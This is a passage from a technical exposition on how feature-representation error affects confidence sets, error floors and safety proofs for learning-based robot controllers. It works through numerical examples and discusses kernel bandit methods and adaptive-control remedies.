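$$\Delta\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left|\phi(z)^\top\Lambda_t^{-1}\phi(z_s)\right| ,$$

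which adds up the largest effect that each observation's gap could have on the prediction at $z$. This sum is never larger than the square-root version. A controller can compute it from data it already stores, although the cost grows with the number of observations. Both versions require a value for $\Delta$, and estimating one from data is a separate problem.

In the free-flyer example, the representation term $\Delta\sqrt t$ exceeds the rest of the radius after about 23,000 observations if $\Delta$ is a tenth of the noise level $\sigma$, and after about 120 if $\Delta$ equals $\sigma$. If $\Delta$ could be made as small as $1/\sqrt T$ for a planned number of observations $T$, the term would stay bounded by a constant up to $T$. Takemori and Sato do this with greedy kernel features by choosing the tolerance from $T$ in advance, and for infinitely smooth kernels the number of features grows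 only as a power of $\log T$. With meta-learned features, $\Delta$ is the error that remains after training.

### The error floor

Multiplying the representation term by $s_t(z)$ shows its effect on predictions. The average of $s_t^2$ over the observed points is at most $d/t$, because the values of $s_t^2$ at those points add up to at most $d$. If the data excite all directions of feature space well, $s_t(z)$ is close to $\sqrt{d/t}$ everywhere, and

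$$\Delta\sqrt t\cdot\sqrt{d/t}=\Delta\sqrt d .$$

The number of observations cancels, so although more data reduce the noise and prior terms, the guaranteed error stops shrinking at about $\Delta(1+\sqrt d)$. If the free-flyer's 32 features had $\Delta=0.01$ metres per second for one velocity component, the guaranteed error would stop shrinking at about 0.067 metres per second, a third of the robot's speed limit on each axis.

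Choosing the data well does not remove the factor $\sqrt d$ from the guarantee. Lattimore and colleagues let the learner measure anywhere and choose a near-optimal design, a set of points that keeps the largest value of $s_t$ small. The design needs at most $4d\log\log d+16$ different points, or about 175 for $d=32$. Without noise, least squares on these points has an error of at most $\Delta(1+\sqrt{2d})$ everywhere, or $9\Delta$ for the free-flyer. They also show that for some feature maps, doing much better takes a very large number of measurements. A robot has less choice over its data than their learner because it cannot jump to arbitrary states to take measurements.

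This amplification may not show up in validation error. Lattimore and colleagues note that if test points come from the same distribution as the training data, the mean squared error is of order $d/t+\Delta^2$, with no factor of $d$ multiplying $\Delta^2$. The factor appears when a guarantee must hold at every point, as a safety guarantee must.

Depending on the feature map, the floor may be well below or well above $\Delta\sqrt d$. *Beyond Least Squares* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2025) shows that with unlimited data the worst-case error of least squares depends on the Lebesgue constant $\Lambda_L$, the largest value that the fitted function can reach when the function behind the data never exceeds 1 in size. The worst-case error is at most $(1+\Lambda_L)\Delta$, and for some functions it comes arbitrarily close to $(\Lambda_L-1)\Delta$ or exceeds it. On an interval with uniform data, $\Lambda_L$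 is bounded for splines and wavelets, at most of order $\log d$ for sines and cosines, and of order $d$ for polynomials. Polynomials do worse than $\sqrt d$ because data spread evenly over the interval are spread unevenly in the polynomial feature space.

*Beyond Least Squares* also shows that ordinary ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, cannot avoid the amplification without adding another error. The paper instead adds auxiliary features and penalizes only their weights. For polynomials on an interval, this keeps the amplification bounded as $d$ grows. A robot designer could try the same with a learned feature map, but would first have to find suitable auxiliary features.

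The $d$ in these bounds can also be an overestimate. If the prior is informative, directions that the data barely excite contribute little to the sum of $s_t^2$, and this sum is often called the effective dimension. *Contextual Bandit Optimization with Pre-Trained Neural Networks* (2025) bounds the mean squared error from regularization in ridge regression on a pre-trained network's features. The misspecification term in this bound is twice the squared misspecification times an effective dimension, which may be far below the number of features.

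### Directions with little data

The floor assumes good excitation. In a direction the robot has never exercised, the precision stays at its prior value $\lambda$, so the half-width of the corrected set is at least $\Delta\sqrt t/\sqrt\lambda$. This half-width grows with every observation, even though none of them provides information about that direction.

For a direction with no data at all, this growth is an artefact of the square-root bound. The estimate there stays at the prior mean, and the tighter sum of Lattimore and colleagues is zero if the prior does not link the direction to the others. But in a direction with a little data, the error can really grow. Suppose that a feature has the value 0.01 at every observation, the prior precision is 1, and the gap is 0.034 each time, always with the same sign. Ignoring noise and other features, the gap shifts the weight by

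$$\frac{0.034\times0.01\,t}{1+0.0001\,t},$$

which is 0.03 after 100 observations, 1.7 after 10,000 and 3.4 in the limit. In a state where the feature equals 1, the prediction is wrong by the same amount, a hundred times the gap in the data. A robot that explores with slow movements near its starting region could face this problem with any effect that becomes strong only at high speed.

Lattimore and colleagues use the same mechanism to make a standard bandit algorithm fail even without noise. For the first half of the run, the only options are two tiny feature vectors, $(\Delta,0)$ and $(0,\Delta)$. The gaps are as large as the feature values, and they reverse the sign of both fitted weights, from $(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$ to nearly $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. The algorithm then chooses between the vector $(2,1)$, worth $\tfrac12$, and the zero vector, worth $0$. It predicts about $-\tfrac12$ for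 $(2,1)$. If the run is long enough, the uncorrected confidence interval is too narrow to include the true value, and the algorithm picks the zero vector in every remaining round. Adding the allowance for $\Delta$ prevents this failure.

*Learning Near Optimal Policies with Low Inherent Bellman Error* adds that such large errors cannot persist for long in online learning. Each visit to a poorly covered direction provides data about it, so $s_t$ is large at only a limited number of visited points. This limits a bandit algorithm's total loss, but it is less useful for robot safety because a robot may hit an obstacle the first time it visits such a direction.

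A controller can also keep its set from growing by using the intersection of all sets so far, or by reusing whichever earlier set gives the narrowest prediction at $z$. Either option is as safe as using the latest set because, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the sets for all times contain the same $\theta^\circ$, and so does their intersection. This requires extra computation, since an intersection of ellipsoids is usually not an ellipsoid.

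### A line fitted to a curve

As a numerical example of these points, let the true function be $g(x)=x+0.2x^2$ and the only feature be $x$, so the learner fits a straight line through the origin. The observations are spread evenly over $0\le x\le0.5$, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the learner has to predict $g(1)=1.2$.

With unlimited data, the fitted slope tends to

$$1+0.2\,\frac{\mathbb E[x^3]}{\mathbb E[x^2]} = 1+0.2\times\frac{0.03125}{0.08333} = 1.075 .$$

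The prediction at $x=1$ is therefore 1.075, which is 0.125 too low. Its standard error is $0.1/\sqrt{t\,\mathbb E[x^2]}\approx0.35/\sqrt t$.

The weight with the smallest worst-case gap on $0\le x\le1$ is 1.166, and the gap is $\Delta=0.034$. At $x=1$, $s_t=\sqrt{12/t}$ if the prior is negligible. The allowance for representation error is then

$$\Delta\sqrt t\cdot\sqrt{12/t}+\Delta = 0.034\,(3.46+1)\approx0.15$$

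at any sample size, which covers the actual miss of 0.125. The tighter sum of Lattimore and colleagues gives $(3+1)\Delta\approx0.14$. The table compares the usual 95% interval with one that adds the allowance of 0.15. Coverage is how often an interval contains the true value.

| Observations | Standard error at $x=1$ | Usual 95% interval | Actual coverage | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
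| 10 | 0.11 | ±0.21 | 79% | ±0.37 |
| 100 | 0.035 | ±0.068 | 5% | ±0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.0035 | ±0.007 | 0% | ±0.16 |

With ten observations, the usual interval is wide enough that it usually contains the true value. From about 30 observations on, it misses the true value more often than not, and after 10,000 the estimate is 36 standard errors from the true value. The corrected interval covers the true value at least 95% of the time in every row, but it can never become narrower than ±0.15.

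The mismatch is hard to detect from the data. Between 0 and 0.5, the fitted line is never more than 0.0125 from the curve, an eighth of the noise level. An engineer who tested for curvature by adding $x^2$ as a second feature would need about 1,300 observations for the expected test statistic to reach 2, a common threshold for significance.

Least squares amplifies representation error when test points lie outside the training range, and also when they are merely rare in training. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) measures this shift by $C_\infty$, the largest ratio of test density to training density. In an example built to be difficult, even a two-stage alternative to least squares has a root-mean-square error of $\tfrac12(\sqrt{C_\infty}+1)\Delta$. If the region most underrepresented in training is 100 times as common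 in operation, this error is $5.5\Delta$.

One alternative is to choose the weights that minimize the largest deviation instead of the squared error. According to the paper, this should avoid the amplification, but only under strong assumptions about the noise. In the line example, the noise is three times as large as $\Delta$, so the largest deviations would mostly come from noise.

### Why the posterior concentrates on wrong weights

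Bayesian regression behaves the same way with any feature map that cannot fit the truth. With Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood of weights $\theta$ is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{s=1}^{t}\left(G_s-\theta^\top\phi(z_s)\right)^2 .$$

As data accumulate, the average per observation approaches

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(\mathbb E\left[(g(z)-\theta^\top\phi(z))^2\right]+\sigma^2\right),$$

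where the expectation is over the points at which the robot collected data. Two weight vectors with slightly different mean squared gaps differ by a small amount per observation, and the total difference grows in proportion to $t$. The posterior therefore concentrates on the weights with the smallest mean squared gap over the training inputs.

In the line example, these weights are the slope 1.075. A slope of 1.166 would be a better choice for predictions up to $x=1$, but with typical data the likelihood favours 1.075 by about 30 to 1 after 100 observations and by more than $10^{148}$ to 1 after 10,000. A broader prior over slopes barely changes these odds.

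Halbert White analysed this limit for maximum likelihood in 1982. The estimate generally converges to the parameter that minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's distribution of data is from the true one. In 2012, Kleijn and van der Vaart proved that, under regularity conditions, the Bayesian posterior approaches a normal distribution centred near the best-fitting parameter, but with a width that generally does not match the sampling variation of the estimate. So a credible set, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence set, can have the wrong coverage even for the best-fitting weights. Grünwald and van Ommen showed in 2017 that when the noise level varies with the input but the model assumes it is constant, Bayesian linear regression can also favour needlessly complex models that predict worse than a simpler one.

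A safety proof depends on the true value of $g$ at states the robot may visit. The best-fitting weights depend on where the robot has been, so a posterior that correctly describes those weights may still exclude the true dynamics elsewhere.

### Enlarged intervals for kernel models

Kernel models usually have infinitely many features, but they lead to the same correction. Bogunovic and Krause (2021), in *Misspecified Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, study a learner that searches for the maximum of an unknown function using noisy measurements. The exact theory assumes that the function lies in the kernel's RKHS with a norm of at most $B$. Bogunovic and Krause assume only that some such function stays within $\Delta$ of the truth everywhere. (They write $\epsilon$ for this bound.) If $\mu_t(x)$ is the Gaussian process mean that the learner would compute from data without the gap and $\mu_t^*(x)$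 is the mean it actually computes, then

$$\left|\mu_t(x)-\mu_t^*(x)\right| \le \frac{\Delta\sqrt t}{\sqrt\lambda}\,\sigma_t(x),$$

where $\sigma_t(x)$ is the posterior standard deviation and $\lambda$ the assumed noise variance. Since $\sigma_t(x)/\sqrt\lambda$ equals $s_t(x)$ for the kernel's features, this is the same $\Delta\sqrt t\,s_t$ as before. Their algorithm EC-GP-UCB adds this allowance to the usual confidence interval and always measures at the point with the highest upper bound.

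Like neural networks, the functions in the RKHS of many common kernels are universal approximators. A designer can therefore make $\Delta$ as small as necessary by allowing a larger norm $B$, which is not possible with a finite feature map. A larger $B$ also widens the interval, because $B$ is part of the exact radius, but more data can reduce the effect of $B$ and not that of $\Delta$.

The error floor also carries over, with $d$ replaced by the maximum information gain $\gamma_T$, the most information that $T$ noisy measurements could give about a function drawn from the Gaussian process. Bogunovic and Krause bound the regret, the total shortfall compared with always choosing the best point, by terms that grow more slowly than $T$ for suitable kernels, plus a term of order $\Delta T\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. Dividing this last term by $T$ gives a per-round floor of order $\Delta\sqrt{\gamma_T}$.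 For a linear kernel, $\gamma_T$ grows like $d\log T$, so the floor is again $\Delta\sqrt d$, up to a logarithmic factor. For richer kernels, $\gamma_T$ grows faster, so the floor slowly rises as data accumulate.

### Algorithms for an unknown error

EC-GP-UCB needs $\Delta$ as an input, but Bogunovic and Krause also give an algorithm that does not, Phased GP Uncertainty Sampling. It works in episodes, each twice as long as the last. Within an episode, it measures where the posterior standard deviation is largest. This choice does not depend on the measured values, so the gap cannot affect it. At the end of the episode, the algorithm computes confidence intervals as if $\Delta$ were zero and discards every point whose upper bound lies below the highest lower bound. The next episode starts with the remaining points and a fresh model.

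These intervals, which Bogunovic and Krause call "hallucinated", may be invalid, and the algorithm may even discard the best point. But Bogunovic and Krause prove that a nearly optimal point remains after each episode, and the total regret matches that of EC-GP-UCB up to logarithmic factors.

Elimination does not work if the available options change from round to round. For that case, Bogunovic and Krause run several copies of EC-GP-UCB, each with a different guess for $\Delta$. Each guess is half the previous one, so few copies are needed (eight for a million rounds with $\gamma_T=10$). A master algorithm divides the rounds among the copies so that the regret bounds implied by their guesses stay nearly equal. It drops a copy when that copy's rewards fall too far short of another's to be consistent with its bound. The proof assumes that the options in each round are independent draws from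 a fixed distribution.

Neither method is enough for a safe controller. The phased algorithm guarantees low regret but never produces a valid interval. The master algorithm detects that a guess was too small by acting on it and collecting poor rewards. A few bad rounds do little harm in a bandit problem, but if a robot tested a guess for $\Delta$ this way and the guess was too small, it would leave its tube and might hit an obstacle.

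### Sharper bounds from 2026

*Sharper Guarantees for Misspecified Kernelized Bandit Optimization* (Maran and Szepesvári, 2026) shows that the factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ is avoidable for many kernels. The paper treats two settings separately.

In the offline setting, the learner has a fixed data set with independent random inputs. The effect of the representation error again depends on a Lebesgue constant, now for kernel regression. If the kernel's eigenfunctions (its natural features) never exceed 1 in absolute value, this constant is at most the square root of the effective dimension. With one input variable, it grows only logarithmically as regularization weakens if the eigenfunctions are sines and cosines and higher frequencies have smaller eigenvalues. Periodic Matérn kernels meet these conditions. The usual Matérn and squared exponential kernels on a bounded region do not automatically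 meet them, but a designer can replace these kernels with periodic versions that differ little if the period is long. Logarithmic growth requires some condition of this kind, since Maran and Szepesvári also construct a kernel whose Lebesgue constant is of the order of the square root of the effective dimension.

With $m$ input variables, their bound for products of such kernels is of order

$$\log^{2m-1}\!\left(e+\kappa^m/\tau\right),$$

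where $\kappa$ bounds the one-variable kernel and $\tau$ is the strength of regularization. This helps if $m$ is small. The free-flyer has nine inputs to its dynamics model, so the exponent is 17. With $\kappa=1$ and $\tau=0.01$, the expression is about $2\times10^{11}$, and the older square-root bound would be far smaller for any realistic effective dimension.

The online setting is closer to control, because the learner chooses each measurement after seeing the earlier ones. For this setting, Maran and Szepesvári divide the input space into regions and fit a separate kernel model in each. When a region has collected enough observations, the algorithm splits it into $2^m$ smaller ones. The allowance for representation error in a region depends on the square root of the number of observations in that region, not the total. The regret bound improves to order $\sqrt{\gamma_T T}+\Delta T$, up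 to logarithmic factors, so representation error contributes about $\Delta$ per round to the bound instead of $\Delta\sqrt{\gamma_T}$. The proof requires the kernel's eigenvalues to shrink at a set rate on smaller regions and its eigenfunctions to stay bounded there. Matérn kernels satisfy both conditions.

For a Matérn kernel with $\nu=5/2$ and nine variables, the factor $\sqrt{\gamma_T}$ that disappears is about 19 after 10,000 observations, ignoring constants and logarithms. But each split of a nine-dimensional region creates 512 smaller regions, and data from one region do not improve the model in another. With last-layer adaptation, by contrast, a few observations anywhere can update the prediction everywhere. The new algorithm still takes $\Delta$ as an input, and its guarantee concerns total regret, which a large error at a single dangerous state would barely affect.

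## From confidence sets to safe trajectories

A confidence set limits the error of one prediction, but a robot that carries a payload past an obstacle needs a long sequence of safe steps that leaves it with a safe option at the end. Lew and colleagues prove that their controller always has such a sequence if the features are exact. If designers know $\Delta$, they can repair the safety part of the proof by treating the feature error as an extra disturbance. The repaired proof doesn't guarantee that the robot will ever find a plan to its goal.

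### The safety proof step by step

The controller works in phases, each starting in $\mathcal X_0$, the robust invariant set in which a backup controller $\pi$ can hold the robot. The planner first searches for inputs whose tube avoids all obstacles and ends in the goal region. If it finds none, it searches for an exploration plan, whose tube must avoid all obstacles and end back in $\mathcal X_0$. It compares exploration plans of several lengths and picks the one predicted to be most informative about the weights. The robot carries out the whole plan, updates its weights and starts the next phase.

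The theorem makes three claims, each with probability at least $1-\delta$. An exploration plan exists in every phase. During exploration, the robot respects all constraints and ends each phase in $\mathcal X_0$. And if a plan to the goal eventually exists, the robot reaches the goal safely. The proof is an induction over phases:

| Step | Justification | Needs exact features? |
|---|---|---|
| A. The robot starts in $\mathcal X_0$ | Assumption about the real robot | No |
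| B. One step of the backup controller is a valid exploration plan | $\mathcal X_0$ is invariant for every real payload | Not as stated, but see below |
| C. The true weights lie in every confidence set with probability at least $1-\delta$ | Theorem on confidence sets | Yes, or there are no true weights |
| D. The true trajectory lies in the tube | The tube includes the trajectory for the true weights | Yes |
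| E. The robot stays safe and ends in $\mathcal X_0$ or at the goal | The planner checked the whole tube | Only through C and D |

Only Step C can fail by chance. The probability that it ever fails is at most $\delta$, so the robot can explore for any number of phases without increasing this bound.

### Adding the error to the disturbance

With inexact features, let $\theta^\circ$ again be the weights with the smallest worst-case gap. Each state component then follows

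$$x_i^{+} = h_i(x,u) + \theta_i^{\circ\top}\phi_i(x,u) + \big(r_i(x,u)+\epsilon_i\big), \qquad |r_i(x,u)|\le\Delta .$$

The planner can treat the bracket as one disturbance and widen its allowed range by $\Delta$ on each side. It also needs the enlarged confidence set with radius $\beta_t+\Delta\sqrt t$. Whenever $\theta^\circ$ lies in that set, the tube contains the true trajectory, which has weights $\theta^\circ$ and disturbance $r+\epsilon$. This restores steps C and D, and step E follows as before. The argument holds even though the gap $r$ depends on the state, because the tube allows every value between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$ at every step.

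The proof assumes that the planner computes the tube exactly. In practice, Lew and colleagues approximate it by simulating a few thousand trajectories with randomly drawn weights and disturbances and taking the convex hull of the results. The approximation converges to the true tube as the number of samples grows, but with finitely many samples it can be too small.

Representation error makes this worse. Suppose the planner draws the extra error independently and uniformly from $[-\Delta, \Delta]$ at each of 20 steps, and the errors add up. The worst total is $20\Delta$, but the largest total among 2,500 samples is typically about $9\Delta$, because independent draws rarely have the same sign 20 times in a row. The error from a gap in the features easily can, because it is a fixed function of the state and a slow robot stays in similar states for many steps. The planner should therefore also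 sample errors that keep the same sign throughout a trajectory, or add a calculated margin.

### Whether the backup plan stays feasible

Step B has a gap even when the features are exact. The invariance assumption is that $\pi$ keeps the robot in $\mathcal X_0$ for every real payload, but the planner accepts the one-step plan only if the next state lies in $\mathcal X_0$ for every weight vector in the confidence set. The free-flyer's payload has four hidden parameters, so the true weights of all possible payloads form a surface of at most four dimensions in a 32-dimensional space. Almost every weight vector in the confidence set therefore matches no payload, and the assumption doesn't cover it.

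The one-step plan is sure to pass the check if $\pi$ keeps every real payload inside $\mathcal X_0$ with enough room to spare. Two weight vectors in the enlarged set can differ in their predictions at $z=(x,u)$ by up to $2(\beta_t+\Delta\sqrt t)\,s_t(z)$. The gap between $\theta^\circ$ and the truth adds up to $\Delta$, and the widened disturbance adds another $\Delta$. A sufficient margin is therefore

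$$2\left(\beta_t+\Delta\sqrt t\right)s_t(z)+2\Delta ,$$

which approaches $2\Delta(1+\sqrt d)$ with unlimited, well-spread data. If $\Delta$ is 1 millimetre per second for the free-flyer's velocity, this is about 13 millimetres per second. A backup controller that leaves only 10 would be safe for every payload, and the planner might still reject it.

The margin can also grow over time when the data are poorly spread, because $\Delta\sqrt t\,s_t(z)$ grows wherever the robot collects no new information. A one-step plan that passes the check now could therefore fail it later, which breaks recursive feasibility.

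The easiest solution is to skip the check and have the robot apply $\pi$ for one step whenever no exploration plan passes. This is safe for any $\Delta$ because the invariance assumption concerns the real robot and does not involve the features. However, designers must establish invariance without the learned model. Lew and colleagues suggest that future work could compute invariant sets from the meta-learned prior, but those sets would need their own allowance for $\Delta$.

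Another solution is to make a stronger assumption. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) requires a safe set that is invariant for every model in the learner's current model set. The model set keeps only models that satisfy all confidence bounds so far, so it never grows. Once the backup controller passes the check for every model in it, the controller passes at every later time.

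### How errors build up along a plan

A small error at each step can become a large one by the end of the plan. Let $e_k$ be the distance between the true state and the state predicted with $\theta^\circ$ after $k$ steps, under the same inputs and noise. If the model stretches distances between states by a factor of at most $L$ per step, then

$$e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\Delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e_N\le \Delta\,\frac{L^N-1}{L-1},$$

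or $N\Delta$ if $L=1$. Prajapat and colleagues use the same sum of powers of $L$ to bound how far a planned path can stray from the true one. For $\Delta=1$ millimetre, the bound gives:

| Factor $L$ | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 mm | 9 mm | 10 mm |
| 1.0 | 10 mm | 20 mm | 40 mm |
| 1.1 | 16 mm | 57 mm | 0.44 m |
| 1.3 | 43 mm | 0.63 m | 120 m |

The factor $L$ matters more than $\Delta$ in long plans. If $L=1.3$ and the robot has half a metre of clearance on each side, the bound allows plans of up to 19 steps. Halving $\Delta$, which might take much more training data or many more features, adds fewer than three steps. Feedback that lowers $L$ to 0.9 keeps the bound below 10 millimetres for plans of any length. Lew and colleagues use such feedback on their real robot but omit it in simulation, to test the learned model more severely. Feedback also uses some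 of the limited thrust, so the planner has less left for the manoeuvre.

The formula is only an upper bound, and it can be absurdly loose. The free-flyer's planner uses three-second steps, and its position changes by three times its velocity in each. If $\Delta$ is 1 millimetre per second for the velocity and zero for the position, a constant gap in the velocity prediction causes a position error of

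$$3\,(0+1+\dots+19)\ \text{mm} = 0.57\ \text{m}$$

after 20 steps. But in metres and metres per second, the stretching factor of one step (for the largest component of the state) is 4, and the formula then gives about 370,000 kilometres, nearly the distance to the Moon. Measuring velocity in better-chosen units reduces the bound to 1.7 metres, which is still three times the worst case. This agrees with the judgment of Lew and colleagues that tubes based on stretching factors would keep their robots from ever considering the goal reachable, even with the exact factor. Simulating whole trajectories, as they do, avoids this looseness and also works with an added $\Delta$.

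### Too wide to reach the goal

As the tube widens, it rules out plans through narrow passages first, then fast movements, and finally any plan that ends in a small goal region. Rejecting these plans is safe, but it keeps the robot from doing its work.

The theorem guarantees arrival at the goal only if a plan to get there eventually passes the check. With exact features, exploration usually leads to such a plan. Lew and colleagues argue that this happens if the task is possible with perfect knowledge of the dynamics and exploration keeps reducing the uncertainty. In their experiments, plans to the goal eventually became feasible.

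With $\Delta>0$, the plan may never pass even if both conditions hold for a time, because the tube stops shrinking. The guaranteed bound on the error of a single prediction levels off at about $\Delta(1+\sqrt d)$, or $6.7\Delta$ for the free-flyer. If the error has the same sign at every step, the 0.57 metres above become 3.8 metres to each side. A robot with a goal region of one metre would keep exploring near $\mathcal X_0$ forever, although a person who knew the payload could steer it to the goal. The tighter allowance of Lattimore and colleagues from the previous section may shrink this tube considerably, but not to zero.

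Lew and colleagues leave two tasks to future work: extending both theorems to $\Delta>0$, and evaluating $\Delta$, for example from bounds on the features and the choice of network architecture. For a known $\Delta$, the argument above completes most of the extension, but it changes the backup rule and does not guarantee arrival. Evaluating $\Delta$ is harder, and the repaired proof depends on how accurate the designers' value is.

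### A controller whose confidence sets must never grow

Sinha and colleagues replan at every time step instead of carrying out whole plans. They consider systems that are linear except for an unknown term $f$:

$$x^{+} = Ax+Bu+f(x)+v, \qquad f(x)=W\phi(x),$$

where $A$ and $B$ are known, $W$ holds the unknown weights and $v$ is bounded noise. Their controller spends part of the input on cancelling its current estimate $\hat f$, by applying $u=u^\star-B^\dagger\hat f(x)$. The matrix $B^\dagger$ (the pseudoinverse of $B$) converts a disturbance into the input that best cancels it. The remaining disturbance is

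$$d = v + BB^\dagger(f-\hat f) + (I-BB^\dagger)f .$$

The disturbance $d$ consists of the noise, the estimation error in directions where the actuators can push, and all of $f$ in the other directions. A quadrotor, for instance, can immediately increase thrust against a downdraught, but it must tilt before it can push against a crosswind. A robust predictive controller chooses $u^\star$ so that the tube containing the trajectories for every possible $d$ respects the constraints and ends in an invariant set.

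To prove recursive feasibility, Sinha and colleagues build a new plan from the previous one by dropping the input already applied and adding one step of the backup controller at the end. The old plan was safe for every disturbance in the set the controller used at the time, so the new plan is safe too, provided that set hasn't grown. This is why the paper assumes that confidence sets never grow.

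Regression doesn't guarantee that the confidence set shrinks with new data, so Sinha and colleagues update the estimate only when the set has shrunk and ignore new data until then. In an earlier version of the work, *Adaptive Robust Model Predictive Control with Matched and Unmatched Uncertainty* (2021), Sinha, Harrison and colleagues also note that the controller can keep its disturbance bounds fixed during a task and update them only between tasks.

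The workaround fares badly once the confidence set includes an allowance for $\Delta$. The controller bounds its prediction error by the largest possible weight error in any direction, which is

$$\frac{\beta_t+\Delta\sqrt t}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(\Lambda_t)}} .$$

The denominator depends on the direction with the least data. If the robot stops exercising even one direction, the numerator keeps growing while the denominator stays the same. The controller would then stop updating and would ignore useful data about all the other directions.

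The controller can avoid this by intersecting each new set with all earlier ones, an option from the previous section. It can then take the centre of the smallest ball containing the intersection as its estimate, as Sinha and colleagues do for another estimator. But intersecting the sets is safe only if $\Delta$ is not understated.

The line fitted to $x+0.2x^2$ in the previous section illustrates the danger. Suppose that the learner collects 10,000 observations between 0 and 0.5 and then 10,000 more between 0.5 and 1. The fitted slope is 1.075 after the first batch and 1.150 after both. The true representation error on the whole range is 0.034, and the best slope is 1.166. Using 95% intervals for the noise, the learner gets these sets of slopes:

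| Assumed $\Delta$ | After first batch | After both batches | Intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.068 to 1.082 | 1.148 to 1.152 | empty |
| 0.02 | 1.00 to 1.15 | 1.11 to 1.19 | 1.11 to 1.15 |
| 0.034 | 0.95 to 1.20 | 1.09 to 1.21 | 1.09 to 1.20 |

An empty intersection at least shows that the controller's assumptions are wrong. Set-membership estimators, which discard every weight vector that conflicts with an observation, can also end up with an empty set. With an assumed $\Delta$ of 0.02, the intersection excludes the best slope but isn't empty, so the error goes unnoticed. Its largest prediction at $x=1$, including the allowance of 0.02, is 1.17, while the true value is 1.20. The latest set alone would have allowed values up to 1.21. Intersecting the sets makes an early mistake permanent, so a controller may do better without it when $\Delta$ is uncertain.

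If $\Delta$ is known, the controller adds it to its bounds on $f$ and on the error of $\hat f$, as for the free-flyer. Since $\Delta$ is constant, the enlarged sets never grow over time, and the proof of recursive feasibility still holds. In directions where the actuators can't push, the controller already treats all of $f$ as a disturbance. If designers know the range of $f$ in those directions, feature mismatch there requires no extra margin.

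The weak point is the invariant set at the end of the plan. Sinha and colleagues compute it from the disturbance bound, so it covers every model the planner checks, and the gap in step B doesn't arise. But if the disturbance is large, there may be no invariant set. Suppose a backup controller reduces the speed by a tenth per step and the speed limit is 0.2 metres per second. A disturbance of up to $D$ per step can hold the speed at $D/(1-0.9)=10D$, so $D$ must not exceed 0.02 metres per second. If noise accounts for half of this, the model error can be at most 0.01 metres per second. With 32 features and a prediction error of $6.7\Delta$, this limits $\Delta$ to 1.5 millimetres per second.

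In simulations by Sinha and colleagues, a comparison controller that treated all of $f$ as a disturbance reached this limit. It had no invariant set, and therefore no safe plan from any starting state, for disturbances that the cancelling controller could still handle. It could not guarantee safety in any of the tasks for the simulated quadrotor in wind.

### Older answers from adaptive control

Engineers faced this problem long before anyone used neural networks to learn features. Adaptive control, which dates back to autopilots of the 1950s, adjusts a controller's parameters during operation. By 1980, researchers had proved that several adaptive controllers were stable if the model had the right structure.

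In the early 1980s, Rohrs, Valavani, Athans and Stein showed how fragile these proofs were. Their controllers were designed for a first-order system, but the simulated system had two additional modes that were fast and well damped. A first-order model tolerates any feedback gain, while the simulated system becomes unstable if the gain exceeds about 17. Fast oscillations in the reference signal, or a small persistent disturbance, drove the gain past this limit.

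To see why the gain drifts, suppose a system follows $\dot x=ax+u+r$ with a constant error $r$, and the controller applies $u=-kx$ and raises its gain according to $\dot k=x^2$. Without the error, $x$ goes to zero and $k$ settles. With the error, $x$ stays near $r/(k-a)$, so $k$ keeps rising, roughly as $(3r^2t)^{1/3}$. Performance looks good because $x$ keeps shrinking, until the gain becomes too high for the real system. The omitted modes are also a different kind of mismatch from the one that $\Delta$ measures, because they have their own states, and the next value of $x$ is therefore no longer a function of the measured state and input.

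One remedy is a dead zone, which stops adaptation whenever the prediction error is small enough for noise and mismatch to explain it. Let $D$ be a bound on their sum. If the prediction error $e$ exceeds $D$ in size, the controller updates the weights as if the error were only the excess, $e'$:

$$\hat\theta^{+}=\hat\theta+\frac{e'\,\phi}{\|\phi\|^2}, \qquad \|\hat\theta^{+}-\theta^\circ\|^2\le\|\hat\theta-\theta^\circ\|^2-\frac{(e')^2}{\|\phi\|^2} .$$

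Every update moves the weights closer to $\theta^\circ$, so they can't drift. The decreases in squared distance sum to at most the initial squared distance. With bounded features, the amount by which the prediction error exceeds $D$ at the states the robot visits therefore goes to zero, and this bound doesn't include the factor $\sqrt d$ from the confidence set. This doesn't contradict the error floor, since a safe planner needs a bound for states the robot hasn't visited yet. Like the other repairs, the dead zone requires a bound on the mismatch, and if $D$ is too small, the weights can drift again.

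Sigma-modification, which Ioannou and Kokotović introduced at about the same time, needs no such bound. It adds a term to the adaptation law that always pulls the estimate towards zero or a prior guess. In the example above, the gain would follow $\dot k=x^2-\rho k$ with a small $\rho>0$ and could not rise forever. This term biases the estimate even if the model is exact. Once $x$ is near zero, the pull lowers the gain until it no longer stabilizes the system, $x$ grows again, and the cycle can repeat. The prior in Bayesian regression doesn't protect against drift in the same way, because its influence fades as data accumulate.

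With either remedy, the usual guarantee is that the system converges to a region around its target. The size of the region depends on how well the features can represent the true dynamics, as Sinha and colleagues note in their review of this work. For a system $\dot x=-kx+r$ with $|r|\le\Delta$, the region is $|x|\le\Delta/k$. These guarantees generally don't cover the path to the region, so a robot could hit an obstacle on the way. Sinha and colleagues combine cancellation with predictive control for this reason.

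### Errors that vanish at the target

A constant bound on the representation error is pessimistic near a resting point that the model gets exactly right. SafEDMD, a design method for Koopman models that Strässer and colleagues published in 2024, instead uses error bounds that are proportional to the distance from the equilibrium and the size of the input. The difference matters for stability. If feedback shrinks the state by a tenth per step, the two kinds of bounds give

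$$|x^{+}|\le 0.9\,|x|+\Delta \qquad\text{and}\qquad |x^{+}|\le 0.9\,|x|+c\,|x| .$$

The constant bound only guarantees that the state ends up within $10\Delta$ of the target, while the proportional bound guarantees convergence to the target for any $c$ below 0.1. For $c=0.05$, at most 0.6% of the initial distance remains after 100 steps.

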